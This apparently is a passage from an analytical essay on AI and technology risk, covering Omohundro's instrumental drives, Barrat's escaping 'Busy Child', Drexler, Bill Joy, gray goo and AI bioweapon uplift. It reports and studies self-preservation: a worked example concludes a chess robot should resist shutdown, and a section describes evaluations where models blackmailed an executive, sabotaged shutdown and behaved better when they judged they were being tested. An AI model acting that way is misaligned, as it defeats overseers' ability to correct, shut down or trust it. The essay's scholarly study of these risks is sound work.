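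Later writers call these aims instrumental drives, because they help with almost any final goal. The robot can have them without fearing death or enjoying power. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years, and its owner plans to scrap it tonight. If it does nothing, it will win no more games, but even a 1% chance of preventing the shutdown gives it 100 expected wins, so it should try. If the owner instead wants to switch it off for a week to fit a processor that will help it win 10% more games, it would lose about 19 wins and gain about 1,000, so it should cooperate.

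The conclusion depends heavily on how the designers word the goal. If the robot's goal is to win only the current game, a shutdown afterward doesn't affect that goal, so the robot has no reason to resist it. It might still resist a shutdown during the game. Ranking the owner's instructions above chess would remove that reason to resist too, but someone would have to define whose instructions count and what happens when they conflict.

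Omohundro accepted that designers could counteract the drives, and he wrote about them to persuade people to do so. But he overstated his case in the talk when he said that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same basic architecture. He relied on a theorem from economics which shows, roughly, that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximises some measure of value, called a utility function. The theorem doesn't determine which utility function the agent has, so a robot that always lets its owner switch it off can also be consistent.

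He argued more convincingly that a goal is hard to patch after a system has started pursuing it. If programmers forbade the robot to alter its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden calculation. If they made it dislike altering its code, it would treat the dislike as another problem to get around. This extends Vinge's argument about confining machines to include barriers inside the machine.

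Omohundro also described how a machine could meet its goal without doing what its designers intended. A chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can change the number and stop playing, much as laboratory rats with wires in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and ignored food. Omohundro proposed defining the goal as winning real games. This is sound advice, but the programmers must then specify what a real win is in a way the robot can check but can't fake, which is the same difficulty Wiener described.

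Omohundro wrote in a passage in Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a publisher's press release, that roboticists often told nervous visitors they could always unplug the machine. He had expected people to hear his argument and start designing safer systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, while some audience members stood up, red-faced, and shouted at him.

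### Barrat's Busy Child

Barrat opened his book with a story based on this reasoning. A supercomputer called the Busy Child is rewriting its own program, and each version is 3% more intelligent than the last. Its makers have cut it off from the internet as a precaution. Within two days it is a thousand times as intelligent as any person. It needs energy, computers and protection from shutdown to achieve its goals, so it tries to persuade its makers to let it out.

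Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison run by mice. The prisoner could offer them cheese, wealth, long life or protection from the cats, who are presumably building an intelligent prisoner of their own. The mice would have no good way to tell whether the offers were sincere. The Busy Child could make similar offers to its makers or play dead indefinitely, and it would need to succeed only once to escape. In Barrat's scenario, it then takes over the resources people need to survive, and humanity dies out.

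Barrat compared the machine, which would act without malice, to a farmer who ploughs up a field without consulting the mice that live there. People inherited some kindness from ancestors who survived by cooperating, but a machine would have no such history. He thought engineers would therefore have to build in friendliness before the machine became too capable, because afterwards it would have reason to prevent changes to its goals.

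The story is vivid, but Barrat leaves unstated some of the assumptions that Omohundro spells out in his derivation. Barrat never gives the Busy Child a particular goal, so the reader can't check whether that goal would require it to escape. A machine whose goal was to finish one proof by Friday might have no use for more power. Barrat also warns against thinking of machines as if they were people, but then relies on readers to imagine what they themselves would do in prison. At one point he suggests that any guess about the machine's behaviour may be as good as any other, which would leave him little ground for calling extinction likely.

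In a *New Yorker* article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Barrat's book made a strong case for being at least a little worried. But he objected to a remark by Omohundro, quoted in the book, that a smart enough chess robot might want to build a spaceship. Marcus pointed out that Deep Blue had never tried to acquire resources.

Deep Blue is limited evidence about whether intelligent machines would resist shutdown. It searched through chess positions, and its program contained nothing about electricity, money or an off switch, so it could not have resisted whatever its goal. It does show that a machine can be superhuman at one difficult task without developing any drives. Marcus himself added that machines that could reprogram themselves might acquire different goals, and that nobody could simply dismiss the risk.

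Scientific American's reviewer welcomed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he found dangerously optimistic. He disclosed that he knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, but he still complained that only about half a chapter dealt with what anyone could do. He also noted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. He didn't share Barrat's conviction that trouble was coming, though he thought it much more probable than a major asteroid impact, a risk NASA was already studying.

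The investor Peter McCluskey (2014), in *Our Final Invention*, a review on his blog, criticized Barrat for dismissing those who disagreed as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, critics who seemed to ignore one step of the argument had often considered an earlier step and rejected it. Many people who had worked on general AI, for instance, found a leap to superintelligence within hours too improbable to bother with. This criticism is fair and matters because readers who can't judge the technical questions themselves will want to know why the experts disagree.

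McCluskey also asked whether a superintelligent chess machine would follow its instructions so literally. Its programmers could tell it to let a human arbiter decide whether it had won. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but software clever enough to take over the world should understand the concept. He asked how the machine would interpret this goal before it was clever enough to understand it. By the time it could, it might already have a cruder goal and a reason to keep it.

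James Banks made a more philosophical objection in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*. He wrote that a machine avoids a hot oven only because some person has decided that it should, so machines will always get their drive from humans. Omohundro could agree, since his chess robot gets its goal from the people who built it. The trouble comes from what the robot does to achieve that goal.

### Do drives come only from evolution?

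Many critics think that Omohundro and Barrat attributed animal instincts to machines. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, rejects the idea that a computer with the goal of winning at chess would endanger people. Human Progress argues that the theory relies too much on a comparison with evolved organisms. Animals struggle to survive because those that didn't left no descendants, whereas engineers set a machine's goals and can make them conditional.

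The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* recounts a well-known argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that has to fetch a cup of coffee may disable its own off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on evolution or fear, because a robot that plans ahead and cares only about the coffee would treat survival as a means of getting it.

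This answers the simple form of the objection, but Drexler (2025), whom Vinge had criticised in 1993, has since put forward a better one. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he accepts that survival would be useful to a machine with a lasting goal, but doubts that AI systems need to have lasting goals. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance on set tasks. It doesn't reward the model for staying in existence, and developers routinely discard one version and keep what they learned from it. Drexler compares this with dogs and cattle, which people have bred to be useful, leaving them less able to survive in the wild.

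In his view, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to "want" to play often, or even to play at all. Training may teach the chess robot to play each game well when asked without giving it a goal for how many games to play. Current models fit this description fairly well, since they answer when prompted and otherwise do nothing.

Drexler concedes several exceptions. Developers can give a system a lasting goal by design, or by accident when they train it by trial and error and reward results. Language models also learn from the writing of people, who value their lives and often seek power, so the models can reproduce these patterns when the context suggests it. He considers such behaviour easier to correct than an animal's instincts because it depends on the situation. He worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media feeds optimised for attention do.

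He would organise powerful AI much as companies organise large projects. Some systems propose plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. No single system needs a long-term goal of its own. This is more practical than locking a superhuman mind in a box, because the systems can do a lot of useful work.

Vinge's commercial argument still applies to Drexler's approach. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about several questions, including what happens in circumstances where people would want agents. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a person needs three minutes to approve each one. A company could save ten hours of approvals by letting its system pursue the goal unsupervised. Approving only the ten most important steps would take half an hour, but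 someone would first have to identify them.

### Goals that nobody chose

Wiener worried that people would put the wrong purpose into a machine, and Omohundro expected engineers, or the machine itself, to write the goal down. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that modern developers instead train a system until it behaves well, without putting in a purpose directly, and that nobody can tell from its billions of internal numbers what it would pursue in a new situation.

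Their main comparison is with human evolution, but they use it differently from the critics. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants. It produced people who enjoyed sweet food and sex, which usually helped them do so, but those people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares draws the lesson that an AI that mostly does what you want in training may do something entirely different once it becomes more capable.

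The comparison shows that a training process can produce goals that differ from its target, but it gives little idea of how often this will happen or how large the difference will be. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again. But they can correct only the faults they find, and a system much more capable than its testers would face choices that no test had covered. McCluskey had made a related point about Vinge's rabbits in 2014. People are sometimes the tools of their DNA, he wrote, which raises the question of how well the DNA's interests are served. They have been served quite well so far, since eight billion people are alive, although birth rates are now falling in most countries.

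*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it. The post questions an earlier step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, where they reason about AI as though it had desires. They don't claim that a machine feels desire. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, yet an opponent who expects it to defend the queen will play better than one who doesn't. The useful question is whether an AI would keep steering towards the same result when people got in the way, and experiments can help answer it.

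In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Barrat still sees the main danger as a superintelligence that takes over the world and destroys humanity, but he now expects it to grow out of generative AI. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he also discusses bias, propaganda and lost jobs, and accuses technology companies of binding themselves to systems they can't fully understand or control. In 2013 he thought extinction was likely unless people began to prepare very carefully, but he now writes that he doesn't think humanity will survive. The reviewer found few alternative views in the book and thought it "frightens more than it convinces", a criticism similar to McCluskey's of the first book.

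### Models that acted against instructions

By 2025 researchers could test some of these ideas on real systems. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) put 16 models from several companies into invented office situations. In one of them, a model that managed a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

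This looks much like Omohundro's fifth step. But the researchers had built the situation so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and Anthropic had seen nothing similar in ordinary use. The models' training data also included many stories in which a threatened computer turns on its makers, so the models may have been continuing a familiar plot, as Drexler's account would suggest. The blackmail would harm the executive either way, but the cause would matter to the developers. They might correct an imitated habit with different training data, whereas a drive that followed from the goal itself would return whenever a model had that goal.

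In a simpler test, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since finishing the problems conflicted with accepting the shutdown. When they reworded the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority even over finishing the work, the resistance disappeared. Clearer wording would not have stopped a machine determined to survive from resisting. In Palisade's later tests, however, some models still interfered despite plain instructions, and they resisted more often when told that they would never run again. The DeepMind result fits a model that is too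 eager to finish its task, but the greater resistance to permanent shutdown looks more like imitation of a human wish to live.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on an approach closer to Asimov's. They had trained o3 to consult written principles against deception before acting. Across their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Plain-language rules can evidently do more than Barrat expected, at least for models of that generation, which are now well behind the best.

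The training also made o3 more likely to state that it was probably in a test, which accounted for some of the improvement. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of trials when it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it stated that it was a test. Barrat had imagined a superintelligence that played dead until its makers relaxed. These models were far less capable and probably had no such plan, but testers already had trouble telling how they would behave when they did not detect a test.

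## Bill Joy's warning and how it differs

The blackmail and shutdown tests examined what a machine might do on its own. Joy, who published his warning in April 2000, worried more about what people might do with new technology, on purpose or by accident. He grouped three fields under the initials GNR: genetics, meaning the engineering of living things; nanotechnology, the building of objects molecule by molecule; and robotics, the intelligent machines that Moravec and Kurzweil expected.

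While thinking about their books, Joy remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a contagious disease he designed. Joy added that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

### Knowledge instead of uranium

Joy compared GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to get, and for a long time it also needed secret designs. Biological and chemical weapons use more ordinary materials, but the programmes that made them tended to be large. Joy thought that GNR would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone, which is harder to guard than plutonium, would be enough to do enormous damage. He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

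The danger then depends on how many people have the knowledge. Suppose 10,000 people could release a plague, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year. We should expect one attempt every thousand years. If 100 million people could do it, we should expect ten attempts a year, even though people are no more malicious than before.

Joy also thought it mattered who was doing the research. Governments developed the older weapons, mostly in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit. He wrote that nobody makes money by publicising the dangers. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired*, Reiss (2003) asked him why markets kept investing in these fields, and Joy answered that investors don't have to pay for the damage if something goes wrong. His answer makes economic sense. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing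 $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. Even a company that cares about its shareholders' money would take that risk for a fairly modest profit.

The contrast between the newer technologies and the older weapons is less sharp than Joy made it. Both groups include biology, and smallpox could copy itself long before genetic engineering. A small group had also already used a chemical weapon. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people, as Amodei recounts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

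The same cult also casts doubt on Joy's claim that knowledge is enough. One member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but he tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. Joy had spent his career in software, where someone with a copy of a program can usually run it. Laboratory work depends much more on skills that people learn by practice and can't get from a written method.

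Of Joy's three technologies, robotics least fits his claim that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Someone who knows exactly how to build an intelligent robot still needs chips, motors and batteries, and the factories that make them. Only genetics came close to needing just knowledge and ordinary equipment.

### Why copying matters

Joy pointed out that one self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The best-known calculation of how fast this could happen comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler imagined an "assembler", a microscopic machine of about a billion atoms whose arm adds a million atoms per second, so it would build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Because the copies would also build copies, their number would double every 1,000 seconds and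 pass 68 billion in ten hours. The original working alone would build only 36 copies in that time.

The table continues the calculation, assuming that the machines consist mostly of carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Number of machines | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 25 hours | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 25 million tonnes |
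| 29 hours 10 minutes | 105 | 4 × 10³¹ | 810 billion tonnes |

Living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which the machines would use up in a little over a day. Five hours before that, the machines would weigh about three million tonnes, roughly half as much as the Great Pyramid, and someone who noticed them then might think there was plenty of time left.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes unlimited raw material. In COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home computer owners, the replicators outweigh the solar system after a couple of days, which is impossible if they are built from matter within it. Bacteria can also double in about 15 minutes under good conditions, but for several billion years, limited food and other organisms that eat them have kept them from consuming the Earth.

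Drexler feared that "omnivorous" artificial bacteria, too tough for natural enemies, could feed on almost anything and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People interested in nanotechnology called this the gray goo problem. Joy quoted Drexler's description and thought a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster.

Self-copying matters more when each copy takes less time. A disease whose cases double every three days would go from one case to more than eight billion in 99 days if nothing slowed it down. If a robot factory takes two years to build another robot factory, 36 doublings take 72 years. Joy thought it was only a small step from an intelligent robot to a species of robots. But the robots would have to reproduce much of the world's industry before they could reproduce themselves, so his argument is much stronger for germs and gray goo than for robots.

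### The odds of extinction

Joy relied on other people's estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more in *The End of the World* (1996). Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy found neither estimate encouraging, and noted that both left out horrible outcomes short of extinction.

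Joy did not mention that Leslie's 30% risk of human extinction covered about five centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 7% per century, which is still alarming but gives people more time to act. The estimate also covered many dangers, including nuclear war and pollution, so it doesn't measure the risk from GNR alone.

In a footnote, Joy added that Leslie's figure would be substantially higher if we accepted the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you are initially 99% confident in the larger number. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If you think of yourself as a random person from everyone who will ever live, you had a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. This raises the probability of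 the smaller total from 1% to about 91%. Many philosophers reject the argument because they see no reason to treat a person as a random draw from a group that includes people who may never exist. Even if the argument works, it makes every cause of extinction look more likely, so it isn't evidence about genetics or robots in particular.

Elsewhere in the essay, Joy describes how physicists worried that the first atomic test, in 1945, might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Leslie's estimate of the risk per century is more than 20,000 times as high. If Leslie was about right, people in 2000 seemed ready to accept a far greater risk than the physicists did. But the physicists could calculate how nuclei behave, and nobody had a comparable way to calculate the chance of an engineered plague.

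### Borrowed forecasts and a programmer's doubts

Joy took his ideas about robots from Moravec and Kurzweil and the idea of gray goo from Drexler, all of whom were more optimistic about the future than he was. His views on nanotechnology had changed twice. In 1989 he told a conference that scientists couldn't ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work soon, or at all, and he went back to writing software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

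Progress in molecular electronics gave Joy a reason to expect smaller computers, but only weak evidence that anyone could build gray goo. A molecule that switches a current on and off doesn't build anything, while an assembler would have to put billions of atoms in the right places.

Joy's own contribution was his experience as a programmer. He had tried for twenty years to make computers as reliable as he wanted, without success, and he thought people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. If engineers can't stop ordinary programs from crashing, it is fair to doubt that they would get a self-copying machine right the first time. The same experience could have made him doubt the forecasts, since engineers who struggle with ordinary software may take much longer than twenty years to build a working assembler.

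### Joy and the superintelligence writers

Like Vinge, Omohundro and Barrat, Joy warned that humanity might go extinct, but his reasoning differed from theirs.

| | Joy | Vinge, Omohundro and Barrat |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Mostly misuse and accidents | The machine's own actions |
| Role of intelligence | Unnecessary, since a germ can do the damage | Essential, since the machine has to outwit people |
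| Technologies | Three, any of which could be enough | One, which could make use of the others |
| Likely culprit | A malicious person, a small group or a careless laboratory | A machine whose makers may have meant well |
| Remedy | Relinquishment, or not pursuing some kinds of knowledge | Safe goals and design, if they are possible |

The table simplifies Joy a little. He also feared that intelligent robots would replace us, and he mentioned stories about robots that escape the ethical limits their creators gave them. But he had no theory of why a robot would do this. Omohundro's paper, which offered one, appeared eight years later.

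The largest practical difference is the role of intelligence. Barrat's catastrophe requires a superhuman machine, but a plague could happen without one. Solving the control problem wouldn't help much with Joy's problem, because a perfectly obedient machine would also obey a terrorist. Amodei makes this point by comparing an AI that reliably follows instructions to a country of mercenaries and asking who might hire them.

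The remedies differ for a related reason. Only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful AI, so persuading them to design it safely would remove much of the danger, at least for a while. The dangers Joy described could come from almost anybody. Making 99% of laboratories careful would not help much, because a contagious disease can spread from a single release, so he wanted to limit the knowledge itself.

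Later writers mostly kept Joy's fear of extinction but dropped his concern about a lone fanatic. In Yudkowsky's 2013 report, a superhuman machine designs molecular factories for its own purposes, so nanotechnology becomes a tool of the AI instead of a separate danger. Nobody sets out to do harm in that report or in Barrat's story of the Busy Child.

Nick Bostrom returned to the danger posed by a fanatic in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few household materials. Civilisation would probably not have survived, and we avoided this because of how physics happens to work, not because anyone was careful. Joy could therefore be wrong about particular technologies, such as nanotechnology, and still be right that we have no guarantee against an easy means of mass destruction.

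### Ellul, Mumford and Weizenbaum

Joy was far from the first to warn that technology was out of control. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964) that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every field, from factories to propaganda. He called this "technique". He thought that once everybody accepts that the most efficient method is best, people have little left to choose, even though they think they are choosing. The American historian Lewis Mumford wrote in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970) about the "megamachine", a huge organisation in which people serve as the parts. His first example was the workforce that built the pyramids, and he thought that modern states with nuclear weapons had built another megamachine.

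Ellul and Mumford thought technology does its worst damage when it works as intended. An efficient propaganda ministry, for example, is worse than an inefficient one. The disasters Joy warned about are mostly accidents and crimes. He also thought the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, which neither Ellul nor Mumford would have said.

Joseph Weizenbaum is closer to Joy because he was also a computer scientist. At MIT in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. He was shocked when people confided in it and when some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. He also worried about misuse and suspected, for instance,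 that speech-recognition programs would make it easier for governments to listen to telephone calls.

Weizenbaum thought his colleagues had exaggerated what AI would do, but his objection to a computer as judge doesn't depend on this. He thought a court would owe the defendant a human judge even if its software were excellent. Joy's argument depends heavily on the engineers' forecasts, which he accepted. For example, his warning about gray goo applies only if someone can build assemblers.

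Joy's essay doesn't mention any of these three critics. Some of Ellul's ideas reached him indirectly through Kaczynski, who had read *The Technological Society* closely and admired it.

Brown and Duguid, who replied to Joy soon after his essay came out, compared it with predictions from the 1950s that every home would have a small nuclear power plant. Enthusiasts expected this to end the power monopolies, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. The optimists and pessimists of 2000 likewise shared a forecast and disagreed only about whether to welcome it. If the forecast proved wrong, both sides would be mistaken, though Joy would have more reason to be glad.

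Readers paid attention to Joy largely because of who he was. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that by October 2000 he was writing or speaking on the subject at least once a week. Some people compared the essay with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, which is an odd comparison, since that letter helped to start the American bomb project. Silicon Valley was less excited, and Wired News headlined its report "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'".

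An insider's warning deserves some extra weight if it goes against his interests, and Joy was still chief scientist of a large computer company when he gave his. That job didn't make him an expert on viruses, however. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a similar warning in August 2026. He said in Weise's *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates* that people in the industry were very worried in private but kept quiet because they were trying to raise money. Joy had made much the same complaint about the silence of people who knew the dangers. Gates thought it helped that he no longer had a company to run, whereas Joy still worked for one when he spoke out.

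### What became of gray goo

In the same month as Joy's essay, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast gray goo could spread. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses "ecophagy" to mean the eating of an ecosystem. Freitas concluded that the smallest plausible replicator might copy itself in about 100 seconds (quoted in steve.blog's *just what we need*). In theory, such machines could destroy the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

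Freitas was less worried than this suggests, because the machines would get hot. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules per kilogram of material they converted. Converting 550 billion tonnes in 10,000 seconds would therefore release heat about 45 times as fast as the whole Earth absorbs it from sunlight. Satellites would detect the goo long before it got that far, so Freitas thought people could react before it did much damage. Slower goo would be cooler and harder to detect, but it would take many months, which would also give people time to stop it.

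McCluskey objected that the goo could first chop plants and animals into pieces that no longer lived, using only what it needed to move and reproduce, and convert the rest later. That would be just as bad for us and would give off much less heat at first. This weakens Freitas's reassurance about detection, but each copy would still take energy, so copying at full speed would produce a lot of heat.

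Drexler largely withdrew the gray goo scenario in 2004. He and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he summarised for a wider audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He said that molecular manufacturing doesn't need tiny machines that copy themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with nanoscale parts inside, would be simpler and more efficient, and like a printer it couldn't move around by itself, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and said that researchers had begun to drop small replicators from their designs more than a decade earlier. If so, the design Joy worried about was already out of date when he wrote.

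*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a similar argument from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which counted five abilities that gray goo would have to combine in one tiny package, including moving around and digesting whatever it found. A factory machine needs neither of these two, because it stays in one place and someone supplies it with pure chemicals.

Drexler's revision makes an accident much less likely. It is a weaker answer to Joy's fear of deliberate misuse, since someone who wants to destroy the world has a reason to build a replicator. Drexler accepted that the laws of physics don't rule out gray goo. But Joy had expected companies to develop the dangerous technology for profit, so that a fanatic would only need to misuse it. If companies have no use for free-living replicators, a lone fanatic would have to do all that engineering himself and would be unlikely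 to succeed.

Drexler thought nanotechnology was dangerous, but he considered how people would use it, in a world of economic and military competition, a greater danger than accidents. He named powerful weapons that don't copy themselves as a more serious worry. His view of misuse is close to Joy's, except that in his account the likely culprits are governments with large budgets.

Joy allowed twenty years for the breakthrough to nanotechnology assemblers, but that period ended around 2020 and nobody has built one. In 2008, for its fifteenth anniversary, *Wired* returned to the essay in *Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer*. Lucas Graves found that none of the three technologies had advanced far enough to make Joy's scenarios possible.

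Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, is much harsher. He calls Joy's nanomachines a science fiction cliché and thinks gene editing looks more promising than frightening. He also suggests that Joy's essay may have done harm, because an American research programme that started in 2000 never pursued Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, possibly out of fear of the dangers Joy had described. He offers no direct evidence for this, and a simpler explanation is that many scientists doubted assemblers could work. If he is right, though, Joy's forecast failed partly because of his warning, so its failure doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

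The closest thing to gray goo that scientists worry about today is "mirror" bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same version. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite version. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating them, because other organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could spread without limit and crowd out other life. The scientists thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. According to Amodei, there is still a lot of uncertainty about how to make them and what they would do. If the warning is right, Drexler's tough bacteria were a reasonable thing to fear, though he and Joy expected them to come from nanotechnology rather than biology.

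### Influenza, and AI as a laboratory tutor

In the 2003 interview with Reiss, Joy complained about scientists who wanted to publish the gene sequences of dangerous germs on the internet. Two years later, researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people, and published its full genome. Joy and Kurzweil responded in *Recipe for Destruction*, an October 2005 article in The New York Times. They called publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that publishing it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because making the virus would not require plutonium.

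It is surprising that Kurzweil signed this, given how much he and Joy disagreed about robots. They could agree here because the case involved one virus known to be deadly and one decision about whether to publish its genome. Supporters of publication said the genome would help scientists recognise dangerous strains and develop drugs and vaccines, and an American advisory board on biosecurity had approved publication for similar reasons. In the two decades since, nobody is known to have used the virus in an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but Joy and Kurzweil were worried about a rare event, and the genome will remain available online.

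Other safeguards have turned out weaker than they should be. Careful companies that make genetic material to order check what their customers request, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing 1918 influenza sequences. When he wrote in 2026, no US federal rule required suppliers to check orders.

Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and says it had a profound impact on him. He thinks it was too pessimistic, and he rejects broad relinquishment, but he takes the title of his chapter on misuse from one of Joy's phrases. He adds that people able to build a biological weapon have usually spent years training and have good careers to lose, so they rarely want to kill strangers, while angry loners often lack the patience and skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between ability and motive by giving anyone the help of an expert virologist.

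The main weakness in Joy's idea of knowledge-enabled mass destruction was that he treated knowledge as something a person could simply copy. In 2000, someone could learn from a library how an experiment was supposed to go, but not why theirs had failed. An AI model can answer their questions for weeks, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer, so AI may bring Joy's assumption closer to the truth than it was when he wrote.

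By mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. These include a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous biological content, which accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. In 2026 Amodei wrote that models without such safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon.

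Doubling someone's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million changes hardly anything, but a rise from 10% to 20% would be very serious. Amodei gives no starting figure. He considers the best objection to be that few violent people may want to use a disease at all, because it takes months, could infect the attacker, and is hard to aim at a particular enemy. He replies that ideological terrorists can be very patient and that one success would be enough. He thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over several years and millions of users.

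Gates treats the problem as current. In August 2026 he said the industry had gone "full speed ahead" past milestones it had once said would call for more caution, including AI that could produce recipes for biological weapons. Mint's *'Token tax' on AI* reports that he wants governments to require assessments of AI systems that could help design such weapons, and countries to agree on rules for monitoring them.

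### What Joy has said since

In 2003 Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written. His greatest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention. He thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed this, though people might have drawn the wrong lessons. He had written two books on the subject and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed any more. The second proposed solutions, but he wasn't satisfied with them.

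Joy later moved into clean energy. Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself* reproduces an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked him about the danger from AI. Joy said that the really dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it is compatible with our biology and can therefore be contagious. He described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as almost shockingly powerful. He also saw "ethical risks and danger" in AI, but didn't know how to slow it down. He had decided to spend his time inventing things people needed, because he was better at that than at lobbying.

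This warning is narrower and better than the one Joy gave in 2000. Genetics was always the part of GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) that best fitted his argument, because germs reproduce quickly without a factory.

More recently, Joy gave a talk at Berkeley on fifty years of computing, from 1975 to 2025. The announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* reproduces, mentions "some thoughts on managing technology" and on climate change, but is mostly about hardware, software and the future of scientific and AI computing. It also lists him as an investor in, and unpaid adviser to, an AI company.

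## Whether development could be stopped

Seven years before Joy proposed relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of dangerous knowledge, Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that no such effort could work. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He thought progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of them, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else finished it first.

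A superhuman machine could be developed even if nobody wanted one. A bank wants to catch fraud sooner, an air force wants better targeting and a film studio wants cheaper effects, so each pays for the next improvement. Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche that a small nudge can set off. He thought people could still choose the conditions in which it started, though they might not know which nudge was the right one.

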